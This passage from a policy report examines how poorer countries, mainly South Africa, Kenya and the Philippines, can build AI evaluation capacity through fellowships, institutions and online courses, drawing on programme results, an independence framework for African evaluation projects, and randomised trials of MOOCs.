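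Condor Camp, a similar event, did report results. According to its report to funders on Manifund, a site where donors back projects directly, 24 people took part in South Africa in November 2024. About eight of them went on to apply for fellowships and other entry-level positions. All passed the first screening, and two got further. Participants also started AI safety groups at the universities of the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch. Two of the 24 worked on evaluations for Britain's AI institute through a group in Cape Town. That is a tiny number, but few of these programmes report how many participants did evaluation work without moving abroad, which is the outcome that matters most here.

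The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, which ran in Cape Town from January to April 2026, offered much closer supervision. Its subject is how AI agents interact with one another and with people, for example whether they might collude. AI Safety South Africa ran it with the University of Cape Town and two research organisations from abroad. One of these, the Cooperative AI Foundation, also supplied money and mentors. The University of Cape Town's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) advertised 12 places. More than 1,000 people applied, and ten fellows took part. About one applicant in a hundred got in, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*.

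Each fellow cost about $20,500, according to Manifund's appeal for donors, *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* (2025). Stipends of $3,000 a month made up 46% of that, accommodation 10%, and the salaries of the research managers, who guided the fellows' work day to day, 9%. The budget has no separate line for mentors, the scarcest resource, so they seem to have worked for little or no pay. All eight mentors whom the Foundation names work outside Africa, at places such as Google DeepMind, MIT and the University of Toronto. The organisers also raised money from two grant-making funds, and the cloud company Lambda provided the computing power.

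The ten fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland, so between two and four of them were from Africa. That mix fits the organisers' aims, which included opening a path for African researchers and also giving people who struggle to get British or American visas somewhere to go. At the closing event, attended by more than 80 guests, Omer Abead presented a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can tell when it is appropriate to share private information. Designing such a test is the fourth task on the ladder, and running it on agents comes close to the fifth. The fellows finished in April, so it is too early to learn much from their careers.

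Cape Town also has a few people who are paid to do evaluations and could correct a beginner's work. Leo Hyams, who runs AI Safety South Africa, led a team of four that completed four "bounties", paid tasks set by Britain's AI institute. The institute also gave the organisation a $134,000 grant for research on evaluation methods. AI Safety South Africa's fellows joined local researchers at a workshop at Stellenbosch University in March 2026, which the Policy Innovation Lab hosted to strengthen South Africa's part in the field. Such meetings provide some of the contact that people in London get over shared lunches, though on a smaller scale.

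PIBBSS (2026), a fellowship that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety, planned its own Cape Town round from November 2026 to February 2027. It offers about 20 places, each with $3,000 a month, a flight and accommodation, mainly to people who have a doctorate or are close to one. It takes applicants from every country, so a larger programme in Cape Town would not necessarily produce many more South African evaluators.

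The Philippines has a smaller scene, but local people do more of the work. AI Safety Diliman, based in Manila, ran a cohort on AI governance that presented its projects in May 2026. One project, listed in AI Safety Diliman's *AI Governance Accelerator Project Demo Day*, tested how language models take sides on the impeachment of Sara Duterte, the country's vice-president. An evaluator abroad would probably not think of this test, and might not know which answers were slanted. Manila Bulletin's *Philippine researchers push for contextual AI governance* (2026) describes the organisers as wanting rules that suit Philippine conditions. An earlier group, WhiteBox Research, mentored fellows in interpretability. Its former learning director, Kyle Reynoso, later held a research fellowship. The event page for *Intro to AI Safety Talk* records that he has since spoken to Filipino audiences about how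 they can contribute. Supporters of small programmes count on people like Reynoso to teach several others for each year of training they receive.

### What MATS alumni went on to do

MATS, which now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, is the largest of the mentored fellowships, and many of the smaller programmes prepare people for it. Each round places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors. Its record is the best available evidence on where close mentoring leads, although it trains all kinds of researchers, not only evaluators.

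In 2024 MATS surveyed people from its first four rounds, which ended in summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 78% were working on alignment (49% as employees or interns and 29% as independent researchers), and 68% had published alignment research. Only 46% of those eligible replied. If none of the others were working on alignment, the true share doing so would be about 36%, so it lies between that and 78% or a little more.

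A newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 replies from alumni of rounds up to that summer. MATS warns that alumni chose whether to answer, that engaged and successful ones are heavily over-represented, and that their views of what MATS did for them are opinions, not controlled estimates. These cautions apply equally to the 2024 figures.

In the 2024 answers, 72% of respondents called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. Mentors who had little experience or very little time for their fellows tended to be less valuable, as the craft argument predicts. One former fellow attributed most of the value to "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". But the score for peers suggests that able beginners get a good part of the benefit from each other. If so, a shortage of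 experienced evaluators is less of a problem for a city, and TARA's model of local pairs with one distant expert looks more sensible.

### Would these people have succeeded anyway?

All these figures are open to the objection that the programmes choose people who would have done well anyway. ARENA made offers to about one applicant in twenty. Eight of its 26 finishers already worked in AI safety or held a fellowship there, and twelve had or were studying for a doctorate. Cape Town chose one applicant in a hundred, from a pool that included published researchers. When people like these get jobs a year later, the programme may have done little beyond selecting them.

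The organisers can reply in two ways. First, participants credit the programmes with a good deal, as in TARA's 41.8%. In the MATS survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the fellowship. But "possibly" is a weak claim, and grateful alumni are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise. Second, the organisers can argue that selectors are worse at picking out strong applicants than the objection assumes. BlueDot's top-rated applicants were barely more likely than the rest to produce a good project, and TARA accepted nearly half its applicants without interviewing them, yet only two dropped out. This reply is stronger, although TARA's applicants had selected themselves by volunteering for 14 Saturdays of programming.

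The objection is strongest against the claim about jobs. It is weaker against the claim about structure, because able people often abandon what they study alone. A physicist with a doctorate may well be able to learn ARENA's material at home in ten weeks and still never do it.

As with BlueDot, rejected applicants could serve as a comparison group. ARENA could do this well because it scores applicants on a coding test, and those who just missed out should be nearly the same as those who just got in. TARA turned away only 25 people in 2025, so its estimate would be rough. To measure skill, either programme could give people an evaluation with planted mistakes before and after the course and count how many they find.

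The objection may also be weaker in poorer countries. A strong programmer in London who misses ARENA can try several other fellowships, go to evening talks and meet evaluators. Someone equally strong in Manila has far fewer alternatives, so a place on a course there is more likely to change what they do. This is a guess, and TARA's classes in Manila would be a good place to test it.

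## The case for building institutions first

Twenty graduates of TARA's classes in Manila would still need model access, computing power, lasting funding and agreement on what to test before they could evaluate AI systems on their own. A company that sells access to a model can refuse them or cut them off later. Large models that anyone can download need far more computing power than a laptop has. Grants tend to end before the next version of the model comes out. Somebody has to agree that a question is worth testing, as AI Safety Diliman's members did when they tested how models took sides on an impeachment. People who would build institutions first think that a country with skilled people but none of these things will mostly supply labour for other people's evaluations.

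Even a well-funded organisation may be unable to get access to the system it wants to audit. Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, software that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match people's records across databases. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, it could not get access to the system and published its methods and human rights findings instead. In Buenos Aires, two civil society groups challenged the city's facial recognition system for finding fugitives, and a court ordered that examiners be given access, which no course could have given them. The examination showed that users had searched for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list of fugitives, and the system was ruled unconstitutional.

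### Who designs a test and who controls what it runs on

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) make this argument in the most detail in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* They call an evaluation independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement and publish their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the equipment. The evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep testing over the years. A team can meet some of these conditions and not others, for instance if it can publish freely but its computing credits run out next month.

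Their framework separates two kinds of power. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, how to test it and what counts as harm. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing power, model access, data and money that a test requires. They also distinguish between people who set the rules of a test, such as its categories of harm and its scoring, and people who contribute tasks, translations or data under those rules. Co-authorship does not count as either kind of power.

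To see how this works in practice, the researchers searched for African AI evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 candidates, read 47 closely and kept 12. Ten of these tested models or benchmarks, and two reviewed evidence or criticised an existing test. Three researchers rated every project separately and settled disagreements by discussion. The projects fell into three patterns.

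| Pattern | Who designs | Who controls the infrastructure | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders, sometimes with African input | Outsiders | Kenya's part in two international joint tests; an American test of medical models on African herbal remedies; a Barcelona study of fetal ultrasound |
| Dependent innovation | An African-led team | Outsiders, or nobody because the team ran no models | Uhura; AfroBench; IrokoBench; a Kenyan critique of OpenAI's medical benchmark; a Rwandan review of AI in universities |
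| Constrained independence | An African-led team | The same team, wholly or partly | Sunbird AI; SAfriSenti; Lelapa AI's InkubaLM |

Only Sunbird AI and SAfriSenti, which had both kinds of authority, got a high rating for independence. Teams with only design authority were rated "partial" at best.

### Uhura and Sunbird AI

Uhura comes from Masakhane, a community of African researchers who work on language technology. Its members translated two English sets of questions, one on school science and one on truthfulness, into six African languages. They then tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic on the questions through the companies' online services. OpenAI gave them free credits and employed several of the co-authors.

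Masakhane's researchers chose the languages, designed the benchmark and published the results. But they could see only each model's inputs and outputs, not its inner workings. The companies could also end their access, and it is unclear whether the team could have renewed its credits to test later models. The questions were translations, so they did not start from African concerns.

Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, studied how much recorded speech a developer needs to build good speech recognition for Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. It trained models on 270 hours of selected audio, tested them on 6,910 samples, and released the models and results openly. A grant from the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, paid for high-end graphics processors, which Sunbird used for about 20 hours. The foundation had no say in the design, and no company could withdraw the processors over a finding it disliked.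 Sunbird will still need another grant to continue.

Part of this contrast comes from what the two teams chose to study. Sunbird tested models it had trained itself. Anyone who wants to test OpenAI's commercial models has to use OpenAI's service, whether they work in Kampala or Oxford. A team can gain independence by testing only models it can download or build, but then it can't say much about the products that hospitals and banks buy from large companies.

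The ratings also depend on how the researchers classified funding. They count a foundation's grant as the evaluator's own resource, because the foundation cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period. They count a company's credits as partial control. Yet they rate the infrastructure behind Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench as wholly external, though all three used company credits, while Lelapa AI, a South African company that used free Microsoft credits to build and test its own small language model, gets "partial". There may be good reasons for the difference, such as Lelapa's venture funding, but a reader who classified the funding differently would get a slightly different table.

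The terms of the credits are easier to establish, and they support the case for institutions. IrokoBench, which tests models in 17 African languages, drew on five sources of support, each with its own application and end date. Amazon's research credits last 12 months. None of the programmes the researchers looked at renews automatically, and none of the commercial ones publishes rules on what users may publish. AfroBench covers 64 languages, and its team made a smaller version that is cheaper for others to run. These arrangements can pay for one good study, but a team that has to reapply can't count on testing each new model as it comes out. None of the twelve projects had access to a company's model before its release, so their findings came too late to affect the decision to release it.

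### Kenya's part in the joint tests

The international network of AI safety institutes has published three joint tests, and Adan and colleagues used the reports to work out what each member did. In the November 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. The American institute's part covered 14 languages, and the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The report names only the three lead institutes, so there is no record of African participation in that analysis.

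Kenya's documented work began with the ten-language test of February 2025. The members had discussed the categories of harm together, but Singapore's institute wrote the guide for labelling answers and built the calculator that turned the labels into scores. It also ran two open models on its own software, Moonshot, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. Kenyan staff labelled the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them.

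By the test of AI agents in July 2025, Kenya had a larger role. Its staff built ten new tasks on fraud, impersonation and phishing, along with the tools the agents would use. France was the only other non-lead member to contribute new tasks. Kenya's staff also translated the test data, labelled results and helped analyse the records of the cybersecurity tests, which Britain led. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments, although the automated scorers were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

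In five months, Kenya's staff went from labelling outputs to designing a test, the second and fourth tasks on the ladder. No record shows them running a model in either exercise, so they seem to have skipped the third task, running a test suite. This table counts the exercises in which each member took each role.

| Member | Led | Ran models | Led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
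| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| European Union | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Canada's role suggests that poverty alone does not explain Kenya's position. Canada translated and labelled Cantonese and Farsi material and wrote the analyses for both languages, but like Kenya, it has no record of running a model. Adan and colleagues conclude that both national income and the network's division of work matter. The reports do not explain why members took their roles, and Canada and Kenya may each have offered to do the language work. Japan ran models in the February test but not in July, which suggests that a member can step back for ordinary reasons. The reports may also describe the leads' work more fully than other members' work, so the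 lack of a record does not prove that Kenya ran no models.

South Korea's institute gained experience that Kenya may be missing. It labelled answers and translated material in February 2025, then ran its own variations of the tests in July. It later worked with Singapore's institute on a follow-up, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which checked whether agents leaked sensitive information during 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee. The institutes describe the project partly as a way to share the expertise each had built. Kenya could join such a project as an equal only if it could run the tests itself.

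It is not entirely clear what Kenya's institute consists of. Nine months after Kenya became a founding member of the network, *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reported that no African country hosted a dedicated AI safety institute or office. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its founders as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices", so Kenya probably joined through an existing part of government. Adan and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2025 paper, now say Kenya's institute has a permanent evaluation team and a mandate of several years, but they found no public record of computing power set aside for it.

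### How much the evidence proves

Adan and colleagues admit that their main result is partly built into their definitions. They count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so a team without its own infrastructure can hardly score well. A better test would be whether teams that relied on company credits later published fewer critical findings, dropped tests they had planned, or stopped when the credits ran out. The study can't show this systematically. Uhura's team published results on OpenAI's models while using OpenAI's credits, so the support did not prevent publication, but nobody outside the team can know whether it made them more cautious about what to try.

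The sample is also small and uneven. It includes only projects with enough public documents to rate, and two of the twelve are Kenya's parts in the joint tests, so the two halves of the study overlap. The study also has no comparison group of evaluators from rich countries. The researchers compared the African projects with AEF-1, a 2025 standard for the minimum conditions of independent evaluation. None of the eight evaluations with an African evaluator documented every condition, but the researchers say that few academic evaluations anywhere would. Until they apply the framework to evaluators in rich countries, as they plan to, it's hard to know how much of the dependence is particular to Africa and how much is common to anyone who tests a company's product from outside.

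The Barcelona study raises a different difficulty. Researchers there trained a model on Spanish ultrasound scans of unborn babies, checked it on Danish ones, and then tested it on 120 patients from hospitals in Egypt, Uganda, Ghana, Malawi and Algeria. After they adjusted it using a few patients from each place, it scored above 0.98 out of 1. The paper credits ten co-authors from African institutions with collecting images but records no part for them in the design or analysis.

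All of this ran on a single consumer graphics card, so a shortage of computing power did not keep the African hospitals out of the analysis. Adan and colleagues say the hospitals were left out because they could not supply the necessary combination of expertise, institutional capacity and authority. Courses and fellowships are meant to provide expertise, so the case supports training about as much as it supports building institutions.

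Cheap projects support the same point. South African universities built SAfriSenti, a collection of more than 115,000 labelled tweets in five southern African languages, without dedicated funding. The team used university computers, paid for some cloud services and relied on volunteers who spoke the languages. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have the computing power they need, but the first tasks on the ladder need little of it. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, by contrast, will not fit on one graphics card. The case for institutions is therefore strongest for the most advanced tasks and for any test that must be repeated year after year, and weaker for the first four tasks when a team wants to do them only once.

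Galdon Clavell and Magaard doubt that more safety institutes would help much, because the institutes' remit excludes systems already in use. They think evaluation capacity grows when there is paid demand for it, so the development banks and foundations that fund AI in poorer countries should make independent evaluation a condition of their money. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion up to 2028, with less than 0.5% going to oversight. A funding condition could also have helped Amnesty in Telangana, since a funder can insist on access before it pays. But it would not, by itself, give evaluators anywhere to work between contracts.

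### What African and other authors propose

The cheapest proposal is to change the terms of the joint tests. Adan and colleagues want each member to get direct access to models and computing power, and to lead at least one category of harm, including its scoring. Members should also have written, multi-year terms and be free to publish separately and reuse the datasets and tools they helped build. Under such terms, Kenya could have rerun its ten fraud tasks on a newer model without waiting for Singapore. Both models in the February 2025 test were open, so the main cost of a similar test would be the computers and someone to operate them.

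Larger plans have overlapping authors, so they are not independent endorsements of one another. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, want the Africa AI Council to immediately bring existing experts together in a working group, then set up a permanent regional task force. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, started the Council. The task force would check whether the models in use met its safety standards and support national units as countries created them. The three researchers expect national efforts to take a year or two, or longer, and think a shared body would be faster and use fewer resources. It could build on existing centres such as the ILINA Program or the University of the Witwatersrand's MIND Institute.

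They admit that little was public about the Council's agenda and that its main purpose would be economic growth, which makes it a slightly odd place to put a body whose job includes finding fault with AI products. A regional body would also have to rely on its member states for legal power. A court in Buenos Aires ordered an agency to open its software to examiners, but a task force serving 40 countries probably could not issue such an order.

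Segun and colleagues propose an African AI safety institute as one of five measures. The other four are an early warning system with benchmarks in at least 25 African languages, a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security, public education about AI, and policy that puts the rights of the most vulnerable people first. Of the African states with available measurements, 26.8% showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. This supports pooling effort, since most countries would be starting from nothing, but it also suggests that an African institute would have few national counterparts to work with at first.

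The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, launched in February 2026 at a summit in India, relies on civil society and research organisations instead of governments. Urvashi Aneja, head of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, explained at the launch that many countries are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, and that local organisations can see harms that laboratory tests miss (Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, 2026). At the same event, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from health services. A local phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", and a model that doesn't understand the phrase will fail to recognise an emergency.

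Aneja announced five projects for the first year. Members will build multilingual benchmarks, classify AI's harms to women and girls, write guidelines for governments that buy AI, develop evaluation methods, and test whether language models help health workers. The buying guidelines may matter most for evaluators, because a ministry that must see test results before signing a contract creates work for people who can produce them. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* lists fifteen member organisations, including a laboratory owned by the technology company Cognizant. The network can decide for itself what to test, but nothing in these plans gives it its own computers or secure access to companies' models, so in Adan and colleagues' terms it would have design authority without infrastructure authority.

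Another founder, Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, warned at the launch that several AI safety networks were starting at once, and asked them to coordinate. Because there are so few experienced evaluators, each new body may recruit from the others.

### What has money behind it

The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, at the University of Cape Town, is the clearest example of a funded new institution. Canada's IDRC and Britain's foreign ministry fund it through a joint programme, and the Global Center on AI Governance helps to lead it. The UK government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa* promises open research, tools that detect risks in several African languages, and training for students and policymakers. The same announcement includes a £2.75 million scheme, separate from the Hub, to study whether AI tools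 improve people's lives in Africa and Asia. That research is useful but is not mainly about how AI systems fail.

The Hub's targets are modest. The University of Cape Town's *Impact & Outcomes* lists training for at least 20 researchers from at least seven countries, six or more publications, and influence on policy in at least two African countries. Twenty researchers is about the size of one TARA class, though the Hub may keep in touch with them for longer. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* describes the Hub as the first of the programme's twelve African laboratories to focus on policy and governance, so it could increase the number of people who study AI harms in Africa without adding many who test models.

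Computing power has also begun to arrive from abroad. In UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact*, Italy's ambassador to Kenya says that 1.5 million hours of graphics processor time have been distributed with Cineca, an Italian supercomputing centre, along with credits from Amazon and Microsoft. That is about 75,000 times the hours Sunbird used for its study, although processors differ in speed. The forum was about getting more people to use AI, but even a tiny share of the hours, set aside for evaluation on multi-year terms, would greatly help a small team.

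Kenya's government has little money to spare. Its AI strategy would cost about $1.18 billion, and the government has not fully worked out how to pay for it, according to The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*. The newspaper also reports a shortage of skilled AI professionals, so money for an institute would not by itself be enough to staff it. Most AI research funding in the country already comes from foreign grants and multinational companies, according to the International Science Council (2026).

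Diplomacy may bring in some of what the budget does not. Capital FM reports that Kenya is working with countries including Australia and the United Kingdom on a declaration on AI safety, with particular attention to children. The Australian and British institutes have run models in the joint tests and would make good partners for Kenya's staff. Institutional twinning has a longer record in other fields. Kenya has also signed a declaration with Anthropic on responsible AI, research and applications (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*). Such an agreement could give Kenya's institute access to models. The institute would then be testing a company on that company's terms, much as Uhura's team did, unless the two sides agreed in writing that Kenya could choose its own tests, publish the results and keep its access afterwards.

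## Whether people finish online courses and keep what they learn

Supporters of mass online teaching think courses could cheaply train staff for AI testing institutions almost anywhere. For that to work, a fair number of learners have to finish a course and still be able to do the work some time later. Economists have run several large trials on whether people finish online courses and what happens to their careers. None of the courses taught AI evaluation, but they reached many of the people a mass evaluation course would hope to reach. There is hardly any evidence on whether the skills last.

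### Free courses in Costa Rica and Colombia

Unemployment in Costa Rica reached 16.4% in 2020, while employers struggled to find people with the skills they wanted. CINDE, the country's investment promotion agency, offered workers affected by the pandemic free courses and certificates on Coursera, one of the largest MOOC platforms. Firms helped choose the courses, and CINDE grouped them into paths towards particular occupations.

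The agency received 8,543 applications, and researchers randomly divided the applicants into three groups. Two groups got free access to the courses and a short weekly email about how the courses could help their careers, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Public Online Job Training Courses for COVID-19-Affected Workers*, a summary by IPA, the research nonprofit that collected the data. One of these two groups also got regular phone calls from CINDE staff, who offered help and encouraged people to finish. The third group got no access.

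Of the people who applied for free training and were offered courses, 42% enrolled in one and 10% finished one, or about a quarter of those who enrolled. The phone calls made no difference to either figure. Men and people from richer households were more likely to finish.

About two years later, the offer had made no significant difference to employment, although people who got it were somewhat more likely to have worked in a field related to their courses. Formal education also rose, from 44% in the comparison group to 48.4%. IPA calls the rise significant and attributes it to people who completed a course. The published paper's abstract on the AEA RCT Registry (2024), a public list of economists' trials, calls it "marginally significant" and attributes it to the offer.

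If the offer raised enrolment by about four points across everyone who got it, finishers alone can hardly account for the rise, because only a tenth of people finished. Some of the extra students must have tried a course, dropped it and gone to college anyway. The researchers suggest that the programme worked partly by motivating people to specialise further when they lacked the skills. A free evaluation course might also send people on to better training, which is roughly how BlueDot presents its own courses.

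*Online Learning and Labor Market Outcomes* (Majerowicz and Zarate, 2023) describes a similar trial that a government agency in Colombia ran among people with student loans. About 21,000 people applied, and a lottery offered some 13,000 of them free certificates from a large MOOC provider. *Massive Open Online Courses and Labor Market Outcomes* presents the results. Half enrolled in at least one course and 7% finished. In formal employment records for the year after the programme ended, people who got the offer were slightly more likely to have a formal job than the other applicants, but the difference could be due to chance.

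The researchers then looked only at people who finished, using an event study, which tracks people before and after an event to look for a sudden change. Formal employment rose by 10% after people earned a certificate, and by more among those on low incomes.

This is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison. Offers were assigned at random, but learners chose whether to finish, and the 7% who did were probably more organised or had more free time than the rest. An event study can remove fixed differences between people, but not the effect of a change of plans that leads to both the certificate and the job. For example, someone who starts looking seriously for work in March may finish a course that month and find a job in April, and the job would be counted as an effect of the course even if it came entirely from the search.

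The randomized comparison in Colombia does not refute the 10% either, because it could not have detected a gain of that size. Suppose half of the applicants would have had formal jobs anyway, and a certificate raised a finisher's chance from 50% to 55%. Because only 7% finished, the formal employment rate among everyone offered a place would rise by about a third of a percentage point. In groups of 13,000 and 8,000, chance alone typically produces a gap about twice that size. The trial does show that giving away certificates has little effect on the average person who asks for one.

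Mass courses could still be worthwhile despite low completion, because an extra learner costs almost nothing. If 100,000 people in poorer countries got a place and 7% to 10% finished, that would be 7,000 to 10,000 people, many times more than the fellowships and camps in South Africa and the Philippines have taught. But low completion would considerably reduce the number of good evaluators trained. Advocates might hope to find about a hundred among 20,000 learners, of whom only about ten would finish if they dropped out at the same rate as everyone else. Promising learners may well persist more often. However, the Costa Rican evidence suggests that having money also helps people persist, which is a bad sign for a course meant to find talent that other routes miss.

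### What a certificate is worth to an employer

A much larger experiment began where the other two ended, after people had finished their courses. Athey and Palikot (2024), in *The value of non-traditional credentials in the labor market*, worked with Coursera on a trial of 880,000 learners who earned certificates in business or computing subjects between September 2022 and March 2023. About 90% came from developing countries, and the others had no college degree. Half of the learners were randomly assigned to see messages in the Coursera app urging them to add the certificate to their LinkedIn profile, with a shortcut that did it in two clicks. The other half could still add it by hand.

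The researchers could follow careers only for the roughly 37,000 learners who had given Coursera their LinkedIn address. Among them, the messages raised the share who displayed their certificate by 2.8 percentage points, or 17%. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives this as 17 percentage points.) Over the next eight to twelve months, 17.3% of the learners who got no messages reported a new job. The messages raised that share by one percentage point, or about 6%. They raised the share reporting a new job in technology or management by 1.2 points, from 12.7%.

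Athey and Palikot also sorted learners into thirds by their predicted chance of finding a new job. The gain was clear only in the bottom third, at about 1.3 percentage points on a base of 11%. The estimates for the other two thirds were smaller and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This is encouraging for people with weak CVs, although the estimate for the top third is so imprecise that the gain there could be similar.

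The researchers checked whether the messages had simply led people to update their profiles, making visible jobs they would have got anyway. The profiles of people who got the messages were no longer than those of people who didn't, and the effect was about as large for jobs that began at least four months later. It is harder to explain how so few extra certificates could have produced so many jobs. Taken literally, the results mean that displaying a certificate raised a person's chance of a new job by 24 percentage points, more than doubling it. Athey and Palikot call such estimates imprecise. The messages may also have helped in some other way, perhaps by reminding people to look for work.

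Even if the whole effect is real, it reflects how employers respond to seeing a certificate. Both halves of the trial had finished the same kinds of courses, so on average they had learned the same amount and differed only in how likely employers were to see the certificate. Employers would respond the same way if the course had taught graduates nothing they could still use, and nobody in the trial took a skills test afterwards.

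The result suggests that a certificate in AI evaluation could help someone in Lagos get an interview they would otherwise miss, provided that employers are recruiting for this work and recognise the certificate. The trial counted software and management jobs, which are far more common than evaluation jobs, so a certificate in red-teaming would probably help fewer people at first.

### Why one survey found that most people finish

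*An examination of MOOC usage for professional workforce development outcomes* (Garrido, Koepke and colleagues, 2016) appears to show much higher completion rates. The researchers questioned young adults, none older than 35, in South Africa, Colombia and the Philippines. Of these, 1,400 had used MOOCs and 2,250 had not. According to *New report*, an announcement by TASCHA, the University of Washington group that led the work, 49% of the users had earned a certificate and another 30% had completed a course without one. TASCHA contrasted this with the single-digit rates reported elsewhere.

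Most of the gap comes from who was in the survey and what it counted. The survey covered people who were already users, while the trials counted everyone offered a place, including the many who never opened a lesson. The survey also recorded whether a person had ever finished a MOOC, while the usual single-digit figures are shares of all enrolments. Someone who signs up for ten courses and finishes one has a 10% completion rate by the usual count but appears in the survey as having finished. Memory probably widened the gap further, because a person who watched two videos three years ago and gave up may not think of themselves as a user.

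So the survey cannot predict how many people would finish a new course, but it is more useful for understanding who takes MOOCs and what stops others. People on low and middle incomes made up 80% of users, and more than 80% of users had only basic or intermediate computer skills. Women were more likely than men to finish, the reverse of the Costa Rican result, so sex may matter less than the kind of course and the country. Among non-users, 50% cited lack of time as a barrier and only 4% cited lack of a computer. Making an evening course free would not give people more time to take it.

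### What helps people finish

Reminders are the cheapest remedy for low completion. In a trial in Costa Rica, adding phone calls to emails made no difference. *Bridging Skills and Employment* (Freund, Novella and Rosas, 2025), an Inter-American Development Bank review of 26 evaluations of digital training, concludes that such light measures are not enough. The same three researchers ran the Costa Rican trial, so the review is not an independent check on it. Everyone in the trial who got access to the training also got emails, so the emails themselves may have helped a little.

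Freund and colleagues judge that giving online learners personal tutors has raised costs without a matching improvement in completion. In Haiti, a four-week course taught 50 people to find freelance work online. It took three to four hours a day, and each participant had a tutor for the second half. The first half covered theory, and 58% of participants stayed through it, but only nine people (18%) finished the course. A year later, those offered the course were winning more freelance contracts but were no more likely to be employed and earned no more overall. A longer version for 350 people in El Salvador cost about $700 per person.

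The highest completion rate for a course that people took online in their own time comes from Peru. The labour ministry and Cisco's training arm gave unemployed and low-income adults 70 hours of lessons in network administration, Python programming and IT support, along with help in finding work, and 66% of participants earned a certificate. That figure is probably closer to a share of people who enrolled than of people offered a place, but it is still far higher than the rates among people who enrolled in Costa Rica (a quarter) and Colombia (about 14%). Freund and colleagues do not explain the difference, but a single course of fixed length with help towards a job at the end is easier to stick with than a catalogue of courses.

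Peruvian learners were more likely to finish if they had a reliable computer and internet connection at home and no young children. The researchers followed participants in government records for up to three years. The offer raised the chance of having a formal job by 0.5 percentage points, a high-skilled formal job by 1.2 points, and an entry-level technology job by 0.2 points, or one extra technology job for every 500 people offered the course. All three gains were statistically significant, a stronger result than in Costa Rica or Colombia, but they show that a general online course changes careers only slightly even when most people finish it.

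Courses with scheduled meetings, such as BlueDot's and TARA's, also keep more of their learners, but those learners had passed a selection process, so the completion rates do not show how much of the difference comes from the meetings. A clean test would randomly assign learners to recorded lessons alone or to the same lessons with a weekly meeting. None of the trials described so far did this.

### Whether the skill lasts

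Almost no study of online courses has tested whether people can still use a skill a year after training. The Costa Rican researchers measured work and study two years later, the Colombian researchers measured formal employment, and Athey and Palikot measured jobs reported on LinkedIn. These measures can't replace giving people a task and seeing whether they can do it, because someone can get a job after losing the skill, or keep the skill without finding a job that uses it.

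The closest thing to a test of whether people keep what they learn in online courses comes from two part-time coding bootcamps for women in Argentina and Colombia, included in a review by Freund and colleagues. Researchers offered places by lottery and checked coding skills two to five months after the courses ended. Women who had been offered a place were still better at coding than those who had not. This is useful evidence that skills from this kind of training last more than a few weeks. But the classes were wholly or partly in person, the women had mentors, and most were college graduates with jobs, so the result is weak evidence about people taking recorded lessons alone.

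Newer studies of AI in teaching usually test what students remember after a week. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, some with access to ordinary AI tools and some without. On a test without AI straight afterwards, those who had used it scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile, and the gain was still there a week later. Access to AI hardly changed the quality of the essays. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), a trial with more than 6,000 American middle-school pupils, also included a test a week after practice.

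A test after a week can expose pure cramming but can't show what learners will remember after a year. People tend to lose skills they don't practise, so whether a learner in Kisumu keeps hers may depend less on the course than on whether she marks chatbot answers or runs tests in the following months. Learners may also keep some skills and lose others. A graduate who has forgotten the commands for a testing program can look them up in an afternoon, but one who no longer thinks to check whether the marking software rejected good answers may report a wrong score without knowing it. No study so far has measured whether graduates keep the commands, the habit of checking, or both.

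### What AI tutors add

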